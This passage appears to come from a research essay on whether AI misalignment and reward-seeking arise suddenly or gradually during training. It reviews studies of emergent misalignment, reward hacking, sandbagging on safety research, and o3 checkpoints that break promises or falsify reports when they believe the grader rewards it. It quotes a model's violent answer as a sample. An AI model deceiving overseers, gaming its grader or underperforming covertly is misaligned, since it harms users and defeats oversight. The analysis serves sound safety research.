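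They compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run, but the arithmetic applies to both. But the arithmetic doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy started to improve when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. So did the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. However, a threshold in loss doesn't show that the improvement took only a few training steps.

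Evidence from single runs is more direct. Chen and colleagues found that BERT's jumps persisted when they used continuous metrics, and when they plotted results against the size of the weights instead of training steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. One badly chosen metric is unlikely to explain such agreement, although measures taken from the same text are not fully independent.

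A smooth metric isn't automatically better either. Any curve that rises throughout can become a straight line if the vertical axis is stretched in the right places, so a scale on which a change looks steady proves little. There should be a reason to use that scale. Log-odds are a natural choice in the selection example because the learning rule adds a constant amount to them at every step. Someone deciding whether to release an agent may have a better reason to use the plain probability, because it measures how often the agent will misbehave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump survives changes to the metric, the subset of data and the prompt, and whether there is a mechanism behind it.

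### A change of objective in the middle of a run

In most of these experiments, nobody knows when the internal change ought to begin. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, created a known starting point by changing the objective partway through. Xu trained a transformer with 51 million parameters on simple stories. About a tenth of the training sequences instead tested whether it could recall the value paired with a codeword. The total loss was

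L = L_stories + λ · L_codewords

Xu doubled λ from 2 to 4 at step 4,000 of 10,000 and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. Most of the network's accumulated movement through parameter space was along one main direction. In both runs, the main direction for the first 4,000 steps was about 71 degrees from the main direction for the last 6,000. Two unrelated directions in a space this large would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the early and late movements were partly aligned.

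Xu describes the path as bending continuously, with most of the bending between steps 4,000 and 6,000. Xu compared the main direction in successive windows of ten checkpoints, or about 2,000 steps. Their similarity, where 1 means the same direction, averaged about 0.80 and fell to a minimum of 0.75 in one run and 0.70 in the other, both near step 5,000.

This smoothness comes partly from the measurement. A window of 2,000 steps mixes movement from before and after the switch, so even an instantaneous turn at step 4,000 would look gradual. The reweighting probably doesn't account for all 71 degrees, because the main direction had already moved some way from the early one in a window centered on step 2,300, which ended before the switch.

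Other measures from the same runs followed quite different curves. The loss on stories fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2. A harder version of the codeword task used unfamiliar distances between the codeword and the question, and accuracy on it swung between 40% and 78% in one run and between 20% and 67% in the other. The swings died down after about step 7,000, and accuracy settled below 20% even though codewords now had twice the weight. The movement between high and low accuracy was mostly at right angles to the main direction, so tracking only that direction would have missed most of it.

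The model still had the ability. Xu restarted training from the final checkpoint of the first run, with λ still at 4 but with the optimizer's running averages reset. Codeword accuracy rose from 16% to 78% within 1,000 steps, then fell to 28% over the next 1,000. The main accumulated movement in the weights hardly changed. A behavior can apparently come and go quickly during a much slower change in the weights.

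*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found even steadier change in the weights of 13 language models during reinforcement learning. The dominant part of the change grew linearly, so the researchers could estimate the final update from an early part of training. The estimated models kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. Steady change in weights doesn't rule out jumps in what the models choose, since a planner can suddenly change its choice while w falls at a constant rate.

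### What to report about an abrupt change

Researchers who claim that a goal changed abruptly should first say which quantity changed. An agent's switch from A to B and the fall in its weight on the proxy can follow completely different curves in the same run. If the quantity is an average, researchers should also say what they averaged over, because the change may have happened at different times for different situations, skills or random seeds.

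The scale matters for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues give, and so does the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, a change between steps 10,000 and 100,000 is as wide as one between steps 10 and 100. Counting steps can also mislead if the learning rate varies, because some steps move the weights much farther than others.

The claim also needs a time window and the length of the run. The 88-step rise in the constant-selection example would be less than 1% of a 10,000-step run but about a fifth of a 450-step one.

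Finally, researchers can't show that a change took less time than the gap between their saved checkpoints. Xu wanted to compare two optimizers at a loss of about 5.2, but with one of them the loss fell from 10.8 to 4.3 between the checkpoints at steps 1 and 200, so there was no checkpoint near 5.2 to compare.

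## How quickly broad misalignment appears in training experiments

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad example. It lets researchers follow something like a change of goal in a language model, one checkpoint at a time. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user wanted for a harmless educational purpose.

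Fine-tuning can change a model's responses drastically. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) gave models the start of a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A model fine-tuned on secure code said it would end the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

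### A turn in one direction

The main evidence for a sudden change comes from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues built small, controlled versions of the effect. Their simplest version uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them, called an adapter. A rank-1 adapter consists of two vectors, A and B. For an input x, it adds

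s · (A · x) · B

to the output of one part of the network. A determines which inputs trigger the change, B determines the direction of the change, and s is a fixed multiplier. Whatever the model learns has to pass through the single direction B, so researchers can watch that direction turn during training.

Turner and colleagues reported that the size of the gradient peaked, the learned direction rotated and misaligned behavior appeared, all within a narrow window of training steps. Truong (2026) writes in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* that Turner's team found such transitions in several model families.

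A language model judge rated answers to harmless questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A threshold like this can make a steady change look abrupt, as exact-answer scoring can in arithmetic. The multiplier s could have a similar effect. When Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*, they set s to 256 to match the earlier work. At that size, a small change in the vectors makes a large difference to the output, much as multiplying a planner's scores by 100 made its choices flip more sharply.

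The measure of rotation compares the learned vector v at three points, five steps apart. It is the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

If the vector is moving in a straight line, these two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A sudden right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. The cosine therefore detects sudden changes in direction. If the same right-angle turn were spread evenly over 200 steps, the path would bend by only 2.25 degrees from one five-step stretch to the next, and the cosine would stay at or below about −0.999.

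Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The rotation measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They also found no clear gradient peak matching the one in the original study.

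This is weaker evidence against a transition than it might seem. Rao and colleagues measured the rotation in the rank-1 adapter, but the behavior scores they compare with the spike and the gradients they plot come from a larger, rank-32 adapter. They also tested behavior much less often than they measured the vectors. The experiment still shows that a sharp rotation can occur without a matching change in behavior, so a rotation alone is poor evidence of a new goal.

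Rao and colleagues also saw misalignment fall suddenly, but apparently this was largely because of a difference in answer length. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and further risky advice didn't bring it back. These sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again.

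### What a gradient peak signals

The gradient norm, the length of the gradient, measures how strongly the loss on the current training examples depends on small changes to the parameters. A peak therefore isn't specific to misalignment. In Rao and colleagues' runs, the gradient norm spiked both when the data switched from risky to sound advice and when it switched back.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied what else changes around the time of a peak. They measured statistically how much a model's outputs differ between points in training, then worked out how much of the total change particular traits could explain. They described these traits with order parameters written in plain English. An order parameter is a quantity whose value distinguishes one phase from another, such as how aligned a model's answers are.

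Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment explained only about 3% of the total change. It declined last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Truong says the order parameters changed at similar times, so alignment may not have lagged far behind the others. But the behavior as a whole changed well after the gradient norm peaked.

A gradient peak could therefore give developers some warning, but mostly of changes they don't care about. An alarm based on the total change in outputs could miss misalignment, because if 97% of the change comes from other traits, a model could become misaligned without affecting the total much.

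### Late onset in twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest of these experiments. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on either secure or insecure code. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 sentences three times, and a judge scored the results from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. The secure version serves as a control because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model somewhat less aligned.

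Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned under both random seeds. Three others were misaligned under one seed. The effect was stronger in larger models, and the first two both had more than 200 billion parameters.

The researchers saved about eight checkpoints in each run of roughly 40 steps. The table shows the last checkpoint before significant misalignment appeared, and how much of the insecure coding skill the model had learned by then. "Base" models have had pretraining but no training as assistants.

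| Model | Last step without significant misalignment | Share of coding skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

Models had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining, and that developers can often avoid it by stopping training early. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the alignment gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply.

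However, misalignment that appears late may still have developed gradually. Suppose that a gap grows evenly over 40 steps from 0 to 1.2 points, which is about the final gap in one of the Qwen3-235B runs, and that the test can detect only gaps above 0.5. Misalignment would then become significant at about step 17, even though the gap grew at the same rate throughout. The sharp widening in DeepSeek-V3.1 is also limited evidence of a sudden change, because the checkpoints are about an eighth of the run apart.

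Different kinds of misbehavior also began at different times in the same run. With the second seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base started to do worse on a truthfulness test at step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the coding task, but its alignment score held up until after step 36. If there was a single switch to a bad goal in this run, it affected truthfulness long before it affected anything else.

Misalignment appeared earlier when the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and stopping training early enough to prevent this meant losing much of the skill. But the alignment test includes questions about harm and safety, so some of the measured misalignment may be the behavior the models were trained on rather than a broader change.

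### Made-up facts before malice

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested for misbehavior far more often, every two steps of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical or mathematical answers that were normal, mildly bad or strongly bad. A judge scored the model from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malicious behavior. Each score was an average of possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so it could change smoothly.

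In the medical runs, hallucination scores rose almost immediately and peaked at about 95. Malicious behavior began to rise at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, its score had reached 31 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data, close to its peak. The runs lasted about 420 to 560 steps, so most of this rise took little more than 1% of the run. A rise this fast fits the definition of a transition, although *Emergent Misalignment* describes the process as gradual.

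Park and colleagues suggest that developers could use hallucination as an early warning, and report that it appears 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behavior. It is unclear how they arrived at this figure. With a checkpoint every two steps, that would be 36 to 44 steps, yet malicious behavior had already begun by step 16. The gap between the two onsets looks more like six or seven checkpoints.

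The warning would also have been a false alarm in mathematics, where the hallucination score rose above 60 while malicious behavior stayed close to zero. Park and colleagues think hallucination is easier to learn because pretraining already exposed the model to many false claims, whereas malicious behavior requires overwriting safety training. They studied only one model and did not test whether stopping at the warning would have prevented the later change.

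### The learning rate as a cause of jumps

These experiments used different models, data and learning rates, which may explain some of the disagreement about speed. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) show in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that a small change in learning rate can make a gradual change sudden. They trained small language models to complete ten sentences with a particular word instead of a near-synonym, such as "longing" instead of "yearning". A preference between words is much simpler than a goal, but the researchers could measure it after every gradient step.

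Their order parameter is

(p_correct − p_rival) · (1 − G²) + background

Here p_correct and p_rival are the probabilities of the two words. G is the overlap between the vectors that represent them in the model, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The background term covers all the other words. For "longing" and "yearning", G is 0.85, so the factor 1 − G² is only 0.28.

With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the order parameter for "longing" barely moved for several steps and then rose by 0.69 in a single step. That was 34 times its average change per step. For "purpose", where G is only 0.30, it rose steadily, and its largest change was just 4.3 times the average. Across five learning rates, a simple rule separated the two patterns in one of the models. Preferences jumped when

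G × learning rate > 7 × 10⁻⁶

and drifted below that value. "Purpose" was on the drifting side at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, where the product is 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ the product is 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the same preference jumped.

Step size explains part of this difference. If each step is 1.5 times as large, the model covers the same path in two-thirds as many steps, and its largest change per step grows by about half. That alone would raise the ratio for "purpose" from 4.3 to about 6.5, and ratios above 5 count as jumps in the study. A developer who sees a jump after raising the learning rate may therefore be seeing the same change happen in fewer steps.

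Prakash and Dontabhaktuni go further and argue that the change underlying the jumps is gradual. They attribute the jumps to the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When "longing" jumped, the gap they measured between the two words' scores grew by only 0.009, but the probability of "longing" rose from about 50% to 95%. That is a rise of 2.9 in log-odds, which a softmax can't produce from a 0.009 change in the scores. Their gap leaves out the lengths of the word vectors and all the other words, so the model's actual scores must have changed much more in that step. The experiment is better evidence that the learning rate affects whether a change is sudden or gradual than that a smooth process underlies every jump.

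Whether the change is sudden or gradual also depends on which parameters developers train. When Prakash and Dontabhaktuni switched from training all the weights to LoRA at the same learning rate, the number of jumps fell from nine to zero in one model and from ten to zero in another. In a third model all ten jumps remained, and nobody has explained why. They warn against applying their numbers to ordinary fine-tuning without measuring them again.

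Learning rate may also affect which solution training reaches. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that a higher rate changed a small model's internal features more for the same fall in loss, and that most of the difference arose early in training. This could help explain a result from Schreiber and Goldstein, who cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. The model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task, but the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. Training may have reached a narrower solution, or it may just have stopped at an earlier point on the same path.

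### From narrow to broad misbehavior

There is some evidence for the second explanation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe answers on one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe answers on others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

z(rate on another subject) ≈ a + b · z(rate on the training subject)

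Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variation.

This relationship can make broad misalignment look like a late and separate event. Suppose that a is −3 and b is 1. When the model misbehaves in 50% of its answers on the training subject, it does so in only 0.1% of answers elsewhere. At 90% the rate elsewhere is 4%, and at 99% it is 25%. The model would seem to become broadly misaligned only after it had almost finished learning its task, although the relationship between the two rates never changed. This might explain the late onset in Schreiber and Goldstein's models, since insecure code is far removed from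 their test questions. However, this is only a conjecture, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not test code.

The line doesn't show how fast either rate changes, since both could jump at the same time. Its slope also varies by model. In one comparison, the slope was 0.16 for an OLMo model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. Training only the last three layers usually lowered the slope for unsafe behavior, so a model could learn the narrow behavior with less effect on other subjects.

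Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar connection with the training loss. In most cases, broad misalignment grew steadily as the loss fell, on a logarithmic scale. They also tried repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate to push a model toward a solution that was equally good at the task but better aligned, but no run found one. If a sudden switch to a separate, misaligned solution were the usual cause, some of these runs might have been expected to avoid it.

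### Misalignment that follows a successful exploit

Rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tests (reward hacking) can also cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) for an example in reinforcement learning.

Misalignment could easily rise abruptly in this setting. An exploit that earns high reward but that the model rarely tries at first could stay rare for a long time and then quickly become dominant, as in the example of two competing shards. Any trait that comes with the exploit would probably rise over the same short period. A steep rise in misalignment would then show when the model discovered the exploit, but not whether its goals had been changing beforehand.

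The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that practice with harmless-looking shortcuts could teach a model a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. That strategy could spread slowly to new situations even if the first exploit quickly became dominant.

### A new goal or an existing character

Whether any of this counts as a change of goal depends partly on where the bad behavior comes from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely to be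 malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

Models trained on the educational examples in Betley and colleagues' experiment did not become broadly misaligned, because the user had asked for insecure code and writing it was evidence of following instructions. Wang and colleagues (2025) found an internal feature of GPT-4o that they could use to increase or reduce emergent misalignment. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining data.

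On this view, fine-tuning need not build a new goal, but the change could still be fast. If a malicious character is slightly more likely than a helpful one to produce each example, an ideal Bayesian reasoner's log-odds that the Assistant is malicious rise steadily. The probability then follows the same curve as under constant selection: it stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. Gradient descent isn't an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but the comparison shows why a sudden rise in misalignment isn't evidence that training built a new goal rather than drew out an existing character.

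If an Assistant character has aims and acts on them, replacing a helpful Assistant with a malicious one changes what the system works toward. That would be a change of learned goal in the behavioral sense, even if the model had learned both characters much earlier. But most of these experiments score only what a model writes in response to a question or an unfinished sentence, and a model that writes about shooting a former friend might still carry out ordinary tasks faithfully. To show a change of goal, researchers would need to give successive checkpoints tasks in which helpful and malicious aims lead to different actions.

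The Assistant can also acquire traits from training data that gives no evidence about what the Assistant is like. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training a model on stories in which friendly, helpful human characters talk about crows in response to a trigger. The Assistant picked up such habits even though it didn't appear in the stories. This suggests that a trait can spread between similar characters, which is more like a shard being triggered in more contexts than like the choice of a new character.

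Li and colleagues make a more direct case against a complete switch of character. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how similar its internal representations of various questions were to those of the training data. After fine-tuning, they scored how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, answers became less evil as the questions got farther from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Distance made no such difference when they instead told a model in its prompt to be evil. A model that had fully adopted an evil character would presumably behave badly no matter how far the questions were from the training data.

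Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also changed the rate of misaligned answers considerably, even though the content stayed the same. The internal direction associated with misalignment after training on medical advice was similar to the one after training on financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77, but unrelated to the one after training on insecure code. So the datasets may not all bring out the same malicious character. Three of the four datasets in the main test were closest to open-ended questions, which give a model more freedom to answer badly. This could explain part of the correlation for those datasets.

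Another possibility is that fine-tuning mainly wears away earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned lost the most alignment. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models' scores on each question with those of the original pretrained models and found correlations of only about 0.3. A return to the pretrained model's behavior can therefore explain only a small part of why a model answers some questions badly and not others.

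These accounts imply different patterns over time. If training selects a malicious character that then controls every conversation, misalignment should appear on all subjects at about the same step. If misalignment instead spreads from the training data, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, it should appear first on questions similar to that data and later on less similar ones. The average misalignment across all questions could then rise gradually even if the answers to each question changed abruptly. Li and colleagues tested only finished models, but testing closely spaced checkpoints on their questions could show which pattern occurs.

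## How values and reward-seeking move during language model post-training

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers chose training data that would make a model worse. Developers normally want to make a model better during post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Researchers have tracked both the opinions a model expresses on contested questions and its reward-seeking through these stages. A model is reward-seeking here if it acts on beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards, even when this conflicts with what users or developers want.

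### Opinions that settle early

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model acquires its opinions. The researchers put 550 questions to successive checkpoints of two Llama-3 models and two Qwen-3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and called for a judgment rather than a fact.

Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o gave each answer a probability of being supportive, opposed or neutral toward the topic. An answer could therefore count as 70% supportive and 30% neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities to get each checkpoint's shares of support, opposition and neutrality on each topic, which could change smoothly between checkpoints.

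*Value Drifts* uses "drift" for any change in expressed values, fast or slow, and reports two numbers for each change. Drift magnitude is the change in a share over a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, changed the model's opinions early in training and sometimes by a lot. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, while machine-written data tends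 to be agreeable. Both data sets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

Nine percent of the stage is short compared with the 89% the model would have needed if the neutral share had risen at an even rate and the confidence interval had extended 4 points on either side. But the change need not have involved any special event. Suppose a stage has 10,000 steps and each step closes 0.3% of the remaining distance to the opinions in the data. After 900 steps, the model would be within 3 points of the full 38-point change, although no step differed much from the one before. Such a curve is steepest at the beginning, when the developers switch to new data. A transition in the middle of a stage would instead follow a period of stability on the same data.

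Some of the shift may also be a change of format, since a pretrained model has to learn to answer questions at all. An expressed opinion is weak evidence of a learned goal, because a model that stays neutral on immigration may not be pursuing any goal.

### Why preference training usually changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. They compared three methods:

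- PPO first trains a separate reward model on the pairs. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
- DPO directly raises the probability of the better answer compared with the worse one, measuring both against the starting model.
- SimPO makes a similar comparison without the starting model, and requires the better answer to win by a set margin.

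The table shows how much the supportive share changed on three topics after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used data set.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization caused little or no change. That seems right for most of the table, but a 27-point rise on climate change is substantial compared with the 38-point change from fine-tuning.

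Most drift times in this stage were between 0.14 and 0.42, which suggests that any changes happened early. However, small changes tend to have short drift times even when they are gradual. If a share rose by 5 points at a steady rate, and the confidence interval again extended 4 points on either side, the share would enter the interval after 20% of the stage.

The researchers suspected that the data did little to change the models because the two answers in a pair often differed in style or tone but took the same side. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO raised the smallest Llama model's supportive share on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better. When the opposed answers were marked as better, the model moved partway toward opposition, but opposition didn't become its main stance. SimPO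 raised the supportive share by 15 points when support was preferred, with a drift time of 0.34. PPO changed it by no more than 2 points in either direction, seemingly because PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

The models' values therefore hadn't frozen after fine-tuning in the way Carlsmith's crystallization hypothesis describes for scheming models' goals. They stayed fairly stable under ordinary preference data because the data did little to change them or the penalty in PPO limited the change. A developer who saw no change during one preference stage couldn't assume that the values would stay the same in the next if the data were different.

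Values can also move in opposite directions in successive stages. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct strengthened during supervised fine-tuning and weakened during DPO. Comparing the model only before and after post-training would understate both changes.

They could also predict the changes during DPO without running it. They measured differences in the model's internal activity on the preference data and calculated how far these pointed along directions that represent particular values. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The method predicts only the total change over the stage, so it doesn't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

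Most of the change came simply from the model refusing fewer requests, and Sun and colleagues think their prediction probably reflected this. A change in one habit can apparently move many value scores together, so a simultaneous shift in several scores isn't good evidence that an overall goal has changed.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers can ask a model for its opinions, but reward-seeking is harder to measure. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its designers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. CoinRun has the same problem when the coin is at the right end of every level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader.

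They did this by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. The documents describe only what someone prefers, never how AI models respond, because a model might just imitate the response. Putting the same information in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might not believe it or might realize it was being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and users preferred different code, treated this as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

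Changing a single belief was not enough either. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law favored a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that learned only the grader's preference could similarly conclude that users share it, and follow it to help them.

The researchers therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers style f and another authority, such as the users, prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that use style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

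gap = log-odds of R (grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − log-odds of R (grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

For example, if the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap in log-odds is 2.8. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the users, and a negative gap means the reverse. Log-odds are useful here because a style that already appears in 98% of answers can rise by at most two percentage points.

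To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. The gaps identified the right authority for the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of coding tasks. The version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of the sets, but less than the unmodified model did, so the method at least detected the direction of the change.

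The measure doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. A model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want it to protect some other goal from further training. In the second case, reward-seeking could rise because the model gained knowledge or adopted a new strategy, while its underlying goal stayed the same.

### The upward trend in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding styles with all six pairings of grader, users, leadership and European law, then repeated each test with the pair's preferences swapped. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint (3 × 6 × 2).

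On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whichever authority the documents set against it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less consistent on two other sets of tasks. So reward-seeking may have grown in some contexts and not in others, as a shard theorist would expect.

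The flat gaps between the other authorities are a weaker control than they seem. If later checkpoints acted more strongly on everything they had learned from the documents, and every gap tripled as a result, a gap of 1 would grow to 3, but a gap of 0.1 would grow only to 0.3 and still look flat. Højmark and colleagues examined this kind of explanation separately, and also considered whether longer reasoning helps a model recall the documents. They concluded that neither adequately accounts for the trend.

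They also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then faces a coding task it can complete only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint. The last column of the table gives their results converted to log-odds.

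| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when the model believed that its grader wanted honesty, and more dishonest in the other condition. Testing only the first condition would have shown an improvement. In a second task, where the model can avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap between the conditions was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

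For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its level before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either percentage alone.

None of this shows how quickly reward-seeking grew. Two checkpoints can show only that the honesty gap widened, and four are not much better. If the gaps at four checkpoints were 1, 1, 3 and 3, the increase would have happened between the second and third, but it could have taken one gradient step or all the steps between them. An increase in every interval would be evidence against a single jump, but not against several jumps in different kinds of task. Averaging over 14 tests would hide those jumps, just as a loss curve hides jumps in individual skills by averaging over them.

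The trend also depends on the measure. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning 30% to 32% of the time and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. These two rates barely differed between checkpoints, even though the checkpoints responded very differently to beliefs about the grader. However, Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work that found an increase in reasoning about graders over the same run.

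Evidence from other models is mixed. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra's tendency to do worse work on safety research without saying so grew during reinforcement learning. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the belief experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. A short reinforcement learning stage, like the 450-step one in *WildTrace*, may partly explain this. The type of training probably matters too. Højmark and colleagues measured an average shift toward the grader's preferred style of 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests, compared with 33 in the original model.

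### An equation for traits that spread

The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, not to make the model side with its grader. Traits can spread unintentionally like this because they happen to accompany what training rewards. For example, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, their descendants also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970.

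The derivation takes only a few lines. Let Pr_t(x, a) be the probability of prompt x and answer a at training step t, and let s_t(x, a) be a score for how strongly the pair shows some trait. The average level of the trait is

T_t = Σ Pr_t(x, a) · s_t(x, a)

A training step changes the probability of each pair by a factor

ω_t(x, a) = Pr_{t+1}(x, a) / Pr_t(x, a)

The new average is therefore the old one with each pair reweighted by ω and scored again. Writing E for an average over the old probabilities, and Δs for the change in a pair's score,

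T_{t+1} − T_t = E[ω · s] − E[s] + E[ω · Δs]

Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1. The first two terms are then the same as E[ω · s] − E[ω] · E[s], which is the definition of a covariance. The result is

T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

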